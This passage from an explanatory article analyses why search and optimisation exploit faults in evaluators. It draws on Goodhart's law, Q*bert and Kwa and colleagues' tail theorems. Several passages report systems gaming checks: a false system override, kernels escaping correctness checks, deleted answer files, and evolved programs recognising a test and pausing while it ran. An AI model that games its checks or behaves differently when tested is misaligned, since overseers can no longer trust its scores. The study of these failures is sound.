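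| Escape from scoring | The players that crashed Rise of Atlantis, the deleted answer file, the PHP repair that always crashed | A survivor or a pass |

The rows overlap. For example, some of Sakana's kernels escaped the correctness check and so were credited with a huge speed-up. The sorting program that returned an empty list fits none of the rows, because it passed an incomplete test without producing an extreme value or crashing.

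The arcade game Q\*bert is the clearest example of a score with no limit. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) evolved neural networks to play eight Atari games, including this one. At each step, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of one network, had each copy play a game, and moved the network towards the 50 best copies. In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to collect points. One evolved network finished the first level and then jumped about as if at random. The game did not advance to the second level, but the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly.

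Lehman and colleagues report that this bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter goes no higher than 99,999, so it rolled over many times. Play ended only at the experimenters' limit of 100,000 frames, and nobody has explained the bug.

The network did not trigger the bug every time. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues replayed the network 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 replays ended with low scores. The average across all 30 was still 263,242, so the other eight must have averaged somewhat under a million.

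Another evolved network scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge and dying with it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that each kill earned enough points for an extra life, but the anecdote collection attributes this to a bug that kept the game from counting the death. If the first explanation is right, the network was playing within the game's rules.

### Which cases fit extremal Goodhart

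Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant proposed that the name covers at least four different mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave a simple model of each.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, and both follow the same bell curve around zero. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, because the other half of its score is expected to come from error. This happens with any inexact measure, but a higher score still indicates a better candidate.

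Extremal Goodhart, where the proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values, can arise in two ways. The proxy may be a simplification whose errors were small over the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change at some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand.

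According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), a statistician can correct for regressional Goodhart by discounting high scores, but extremal Goodhart involves a sharp change as a system scales up, so data from the ordinary range give little warning of it.

The simulated swimmers fit the first version well, because selection for speed favoured fast twitching, and the Euler method's error was larger for fast movements than for slow ones. The carbon physicists' model also fits if its energy formula fell towards minus infinity as atoms came together.

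The brake controllers resemble the wind gauge because the simulator calculated ordinary forces correctly and failed on an exceptional value. But the definition refers to extreme values of the proxy, and a penalty of zero is extreme only in that programs that don't exploit the fault almost never achieve it. The five-in-a-row player fits the definition less well, because its wins looked like any other player's.

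Deleted answer files and altered timers are closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and leaves the goal untouched, as when a teacher changes the grades. They class this under causal Goodhart, where the person relying on the measure is also the one who interferes with it. The match is loose because the candidate interfered in the software cases. The crashes in Rise of Atlantis are simply a fault in the selection rule, since the players had no scores and the zombie troop involved no large numbers.

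Formulas with hidden poles began as a case of regressional Goodhart, because selection favoured poles that helped a formula fit measurement errors. But between the data points, the error those poles caused had no limit.

The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, requires an agent with aims of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the term to a trained model that actively manipulates its proxy. It describes the models in its experiments as too weak to do this, and warns that the trends it measured may break down once models can. Among the evolutionary cases, AlphaEvolve's false system override in the logic puzzle is the closest to adversarial Goodhart. The older cases don't qualify because random mutation has no aims.

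### How many candidates it takes to find a fault

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 triggers a fault. The chance that at least one of *n* independent random candidates triggers it is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ, since each candidate misses it with probability 0.99999.

| Candidates tried | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 69,000 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

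A pilot run of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly miss a fault that only one candidate in 100,000 triggers. Feldt's published brake experiment scored 200,000 programs in each of its 80 runs, so it would have met such a fault about 160 times in total. Ten independent faults, each triggered by one candidate in a million, together carry about the same risk as one fault triggered by one in 100,000.

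How far to trust a perfect score depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the fault in the evaluator. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits the fault and one in 10 million solves the task, exploits outnumber real solutions by 100 to 1. With the same fault and an easier task that one candidate in 1,000 solves, the ratio is reversed. More search doesn't change these ratios as long as the trials are independent. On the hard task, enough extra search will produce a perfect score, but that score will almost certainly come from an exploit.

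Trials in evolution are not independent, which can help or hinder the discovery of a fault. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each occurring in one of every 1,000 mutations. Random sampling would need about a million candidates to find both together. If the first change alone improves the score, selection spreads it through the population, and the search needs only a few thousand candidates in all. Twitching could have evolved this way, since a slightly faster twitch gains slightly more energy.

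If the first change lowers the score, selection removes it before the second can occur. Similarly, one variant of population-based training discarded stumbling cheetah agents before they could learn to roll. A population of close relatives also explores less than the same number of random candidates, so it may never come near a distant fault, though it may hit a nearby one constantly.

Selection has its largest effect after the search first finds an exploit. A random sample of 200,000 candidates would contain about two exploits. After an evolutionary run has scored the same number, its final population may consist entirely of exploits, because each generation copies them from the last. But if each survivor leaves two offspring and mutation breaks the exploit in more than half of them, the exploit's lineage tends to die out unless the program also keeps an unaltered copy of the best candidate.

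The method behind the Q\*bert result makes a lone exploit even harder to keep. It takes a weighted average of the best 50 candidates rather than copying the best one, and the weighting formula gives the top candidate about 8 per cent of the total. A single network that triggered the blinking platforms by chance would have had little influence on the next step. The trick was more likely to persist if many neighbouring networks could also do it.

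### When a higher score indicates a worse candidate

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that how far a fault separates score from quality depends on how common very large errors are. They write the score as the sum of true quality and error, and examine how average quality among candidates that score above a cutoff changes as the cutoff rises.

An error has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. A bell curve has a light tail. A chance that falls like 1/*x*² gives a heavy one. According to their theorem, average quality above the cutoff falls back to the average of the whole population if four conditions hold:

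- The error is independent of quality.
- Quality has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- Very high quality is much rarer than an equally large error. Even after multiplication by *x*ᵖ, for some *p* greater than 1, the chance that quality exceeds *x* becomes negligible beside the chance that the error does.

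In that limit, the highest scorers are no better than candidates drawn at random. A companion theorem covers errors that have very light tails and are independent of quality. If quality has a finite average but no upper bound, the average quality of candidates above the cutoff rises without bound as the cutoff rises.

A hypothetical evaluator illustrates the theorem. Candidate quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores 999 in 1,000 candidates exactly. It adds an error of at least 1 to the remaining one, and the chance that this error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*².

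| Cutoff score | One candidate above the cutoff in every | Their average quality | Average quality if the evaluator had no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 660 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 8,900 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 97,000 | 0.2 | 10.1 |

The top scorer among several hundred candidates would usually be good, but among 20,000 it would usually be little better than average, despite its higher score. Only about one candidate in 3.5 million would correctly score above 5, so even rare faulty scores far outnumber correct ones in that range. For this evaluator, stronger search widens the gap and, beyond a certain point, also returns worse candidates.

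Dividing by a number close to zero produces heavy tails. Suppose PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds for a task, and a timing fault makes the recorded time for a new kernel equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 milliseconds. The speed-up exceeds 100 when the recorded time is below 0.1 milliseconds, which happens one time in 100. In general, the chance of a speed-up above *s* is 1/*s*, an even heavier tail than the one in the table. The error near a pole in an evolved formula follows the same law.

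Circle packing is at the other extreme. A tolerance of one millionth can add at most 0.0000156 to the total radius of 26 circles, so stronger search cannot widen the gap beyond that amount.

Strictly speaking, no score stored in a computer has a heavy tail, because the number format has a largest finite value. Kwa and colleagues treat an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values. A 64-bit floating-point number can reach about 10³⁰⁸, so the format allows errors large enough to meet that condition.

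### Penalties for straying, and replies to the theorem

The subtitle of *Catastrophic Goodhart* refers to a different result, about training language models. Developers often train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a second program that imitates human judgements. To limit the damage from errors in those scores, they subtract a penalty based on how far the trained model's behaviour differs from the original's. They usually measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for each output.

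If the original model's scores have a heavy tail, another model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL penalty. Suppose the original model scores above *x* with probability 1/*x*³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 1,000 adds at least about 1 point to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.013. Raising the chance of a score above a million to one in a million also adds at least about 1 point, with a divergence of only about 0.00003. The result holds even if error and quality are not independent. However, it shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to produce other models.

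Kwa and colleagues also measured real reward models. In one test, the scores that a model called Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 generated texts roughly followed a bell curve. A test on random strings was less clear. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that too much optimisation against small reward models lowers true quality, which should not happen if light-tailed errors are harmless. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on quality, which breaks a condition of the reassuring theorem.

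Kwa and colleagues give an example of how dependence between quality and error can stop stronger selection from improving quality. Quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre candidates, with quality between −1 and 1, receive a light-tailed random error, and all others are scored exactly. If the error is large enough, almost every very high score comes from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues put the average quality of top scorers at 0 in the limit. The correct figure is 1, because the better mediocre candidates need less error to reach a high score, but quality still stops improving.

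When a solution exploits an evaluator fault, the error in its score usually depends on how well it did the task. A program that deletes the answer file usually hasn't done the task, and a kernel that returns leftover memory has done no calculation. The assumption that error and performance are independent fits random measurement noise much better than it fits exploits.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also tie the outcome to the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent in two cases. When quality and error have a joint normal distribution and quality varies more than error, quality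 keeps rising with the score even if quality and error are correlated.

In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to go with low quality, so average quality among top scorers falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. If the chance of an error above *x* falls like 1/*x*², raising the score cutoff tenfold cuts average quality about a hundredfold. If it falls like 1/*x*³, the cut is about a thousandfold. The lighter tail therefore reduces quality more, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. The relationship between errors and quality can matter as much as the size of the errors.

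*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. It replaces the KL penalty with a limit on the Rényi divergence, a related measure that weights large changes in probability more heavily. For a broad family of tails, this limit also bounds the average score. The paper then covers the simplest kind of selection, which generates *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the chance of a score above *x* falls like exp(−*x*ᶿ), the expected gain in score grows no faster than (log *n*) to the power 1/θ.

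Going from 1,000 candidates to a million doubles log *n*. The expected gain then grows by a factor of about 1.4 when θ = 2, as for a bell curve, and about 4 when θ = 1/2, which is heavy-tailed. The timing fault described above lies outside this family because its tail is 1/*s*. With such a tail, the largest of *n* speed-ups typically grows in proportion to *n*, so it would rise a thousandfold. The bound limits how fast the score can grow but doesn't guarantee that the candidates are good.

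One response is to search less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues theoretically that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also argues that an agent with sufficiently restricted capabilities can use the same proxy to improve on the present state. The table for the invented evaluator shows a similar pattern, with the best results at around 660 candidates. But an experimenter who doesn't know about the fault can't tell from the scores when to stop, because they keep rising past that point.

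### What a cap on the score fixes

Another response is to cap the score, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) suggested. A cap keeps one absurd result from dominating an average, and a candidate that has reached the cap gains nothing by exploiting a fault further.

Capping the invented evaluator at 3 would help a great deal, because every candidate that scores 3 or more would tie, and a random choice among them would have an average quality of 3.0 however long the search ran. However, a candidate of quality 5 would no longer rank above one of quality 3. The level of the cap also matters, since with a cap of 5, a long search would fill the top rank with candidates whose average quality is 0.5.

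A cap limits how much an exploit can gain, but it doesn't put legitimate candidates ahead of it. Many evolutionary methods, including the one that found the Q\*bert bug, use only the order of the scores, so a 1,000-fold speed-up has no more influence than a 3-fold one if each ranks first. A cap at 2 would turn the exploit's lead into a tie, and its descendants could still take over the population by chance or because they survive mutation better. Where a limit is known, rejecting impossible scores works better than capping them. AlphaEvolve's first checker could have rejected any function that scored above 0.411, because mathematicians had already proved that no function can score higher.

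A cap's effect also depends on what it limits. Experimenters who train programs on Atari games often limit the change in score at each moment to between −1 and 1. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, but doing so would probably not have removed the reward for the Q\*bert bug. The bug gave points in a long stream, so even with a limit on each gain, the total would have kept growing until the frames ran out, unless the total was capped too.

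Caps do little against the other two kinds of false success. The brake controllers had a perfect score and the five-in-a-row player had ordinary wins, so neither would have exceeded a sensible cap. The Atlantis players had no scores to cap. Code that replaces any score greater than the cap also leaves NaN unchanged, because NaN is not greater than anything.

Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback of capping rewards when the goal itself has a heavy tail. A program that trades shares can make or lose enormous sums on a few days. If its developers cap the reward, the reward gives it no incentive to account for the size of those gains and losses. A cap on kernel speed-ups could similarly hide a real breakthrough.

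In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) instead propose adjusting the selection rule according to how the scores of a language model's candidate answers are distributed near the maximum. If high scores are rare, their program strongly favours the top candidate. If many candidates score near the maximum, it spreads its choice more widely, because the reward model may have overrated them. They call this second case heavy-tailed, but their scores lie between 0 and 1, so the term does not mean what it means in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A sudden crowd of perfect scores was also the first sign of the deleted answer file. Spreading the choice would not have helped there, because every candidate in the crowd had a perfect score for the same bad reason.

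### Early exploits, patches and missing counts

Some exploits appeared very early, which counts against the idea that only powerful search finds faults. Feldt's controllers looked nearly perfect almost immediately, and distant moves may have been present in the first generation of five-in-a-row players. These cases are still consistent with longer searches finding more faults, because a fault that one candidate in 50 triggers turns up at once, while rarer faults take longer to find. The Q\*bert network averaged 8,000 points after the equivalent of one hour of training on 800 processors and 263,242 after five hours, so the exploit probably became reliable only in the later hours.

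Experimenters can also patch a fault once they find it, and most of the searches above went on to produce valid results. But a patch may expose another fault. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, at first scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that never left the ground. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started lowest had risen. Evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole. It toppled forwards and swung its foot into the air, which improved the score nearly tenfold.

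Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. His first system tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test, whose inputs never changed, and stopped copying themselves while it ran. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them passed the test. The third version, which worked, tracked how fast each line of programs was actually copying itself.

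Patching an evaluator probably protects it only against searches about as strong as the ones that tested the patch. Suppose an evaluator has three faults, and one random candidate in 10,000 triggers the first, one in 100,000 the second and one in a million the third. A run of 200,000 candidates will almost certainly find the first fault and has an 86 per cent chance of finding the second. If the experimenter repairs both, another run of the same length has only an 18 per cent chance of finding the third, so the evaluator will probably look sound. If someone later runs a search five times as long, the chance rises to 63 per cent.

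Absurd scores are easy to spot, which helps catch faults in evaluators that have no maximum score. Forfeited matches and imprecise kernels are much harder to catch this way because their scores look ordinary. Someone also has to check the results, because an automated search that copies its best candidates into the next round without inspection can build on an absurd result for days.

The biggest weakness in the evidence is that it doesn't include a count of runs without exploits. The anecdotes come from a self-described "greatest hits" collection, which can't show whether stronger searches produce exploits more often. If experimenters ran a million evolutionary searches over those decades, the collection's 32 surprises would be unremarkable.

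Some studies also report their uneventful runs. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their method with a reconstruction of one from OpenAI, giving each method three long runs on each of eight games. Only one of those 48 runs has an average score that suggests the agent triggered the blinking platforms. The proportion was much higher in symbolic regression, where 42 per cent of runs with protected operators failed on the test points. In one kernel benchmark, 14.5 per cent of submissions broke the rules. The rate evidently depends on the evaluator, so no single figure describes evolutionary search in general.

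None of these counts isolates the effect of search strength. A direct test would take one evaluator with a known fault, run the same method for different lengths of time, and measure both the score and the true quality of each winning solution. The Q\*bert runs come close to this test, with scores after one hour and after five hours, but only one run found the large exploit.

### When underflow helped

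Evolution can also use a numerical fault to do the task better. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes an experiment with neural networks that had no activation functions, so each layer only multiplied its inputs by weights and added the results. In exact arithmetic, a stack of such layers can do no more than a single layer, because the weights of all the layers can be combined into one set.

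Computer arithmetic breaks this rule near zero. In the software that OpenAI used, many operations on 32-bit numbers replaced any result smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero. The experimenters scaled the signals down to around this size, where the cutoff works like a switch. A stack of layers with switches between them can do far more than a single layer.

The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It assumes exact arithmetic, so it can't detect the switches. Evolution strategies, the family of methods that also found the Q\*bert bug, try altered weights and use the score the network actually gets.

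| Training method | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies | Over 99% | 96.7% |

Evolution cut the errors on the test images from 8 per cent to 3.3 per cent. This was not an exploit, because the evaluator counted correct answers properly and the network also did well on images it had not seen in training. The rounding fault was inside the candidate and helped it do the task, whereas the fault in the brake simulator was in the code that produced the score.

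The improvement ties the network to one kind of arithmetic. The switches would move or disappear with 64-bit numbers, or on hardware that keeps very small numbers instead of replacing them with zero. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar dependence in a physical circuit, which Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did so perfectly, but it relied on peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.
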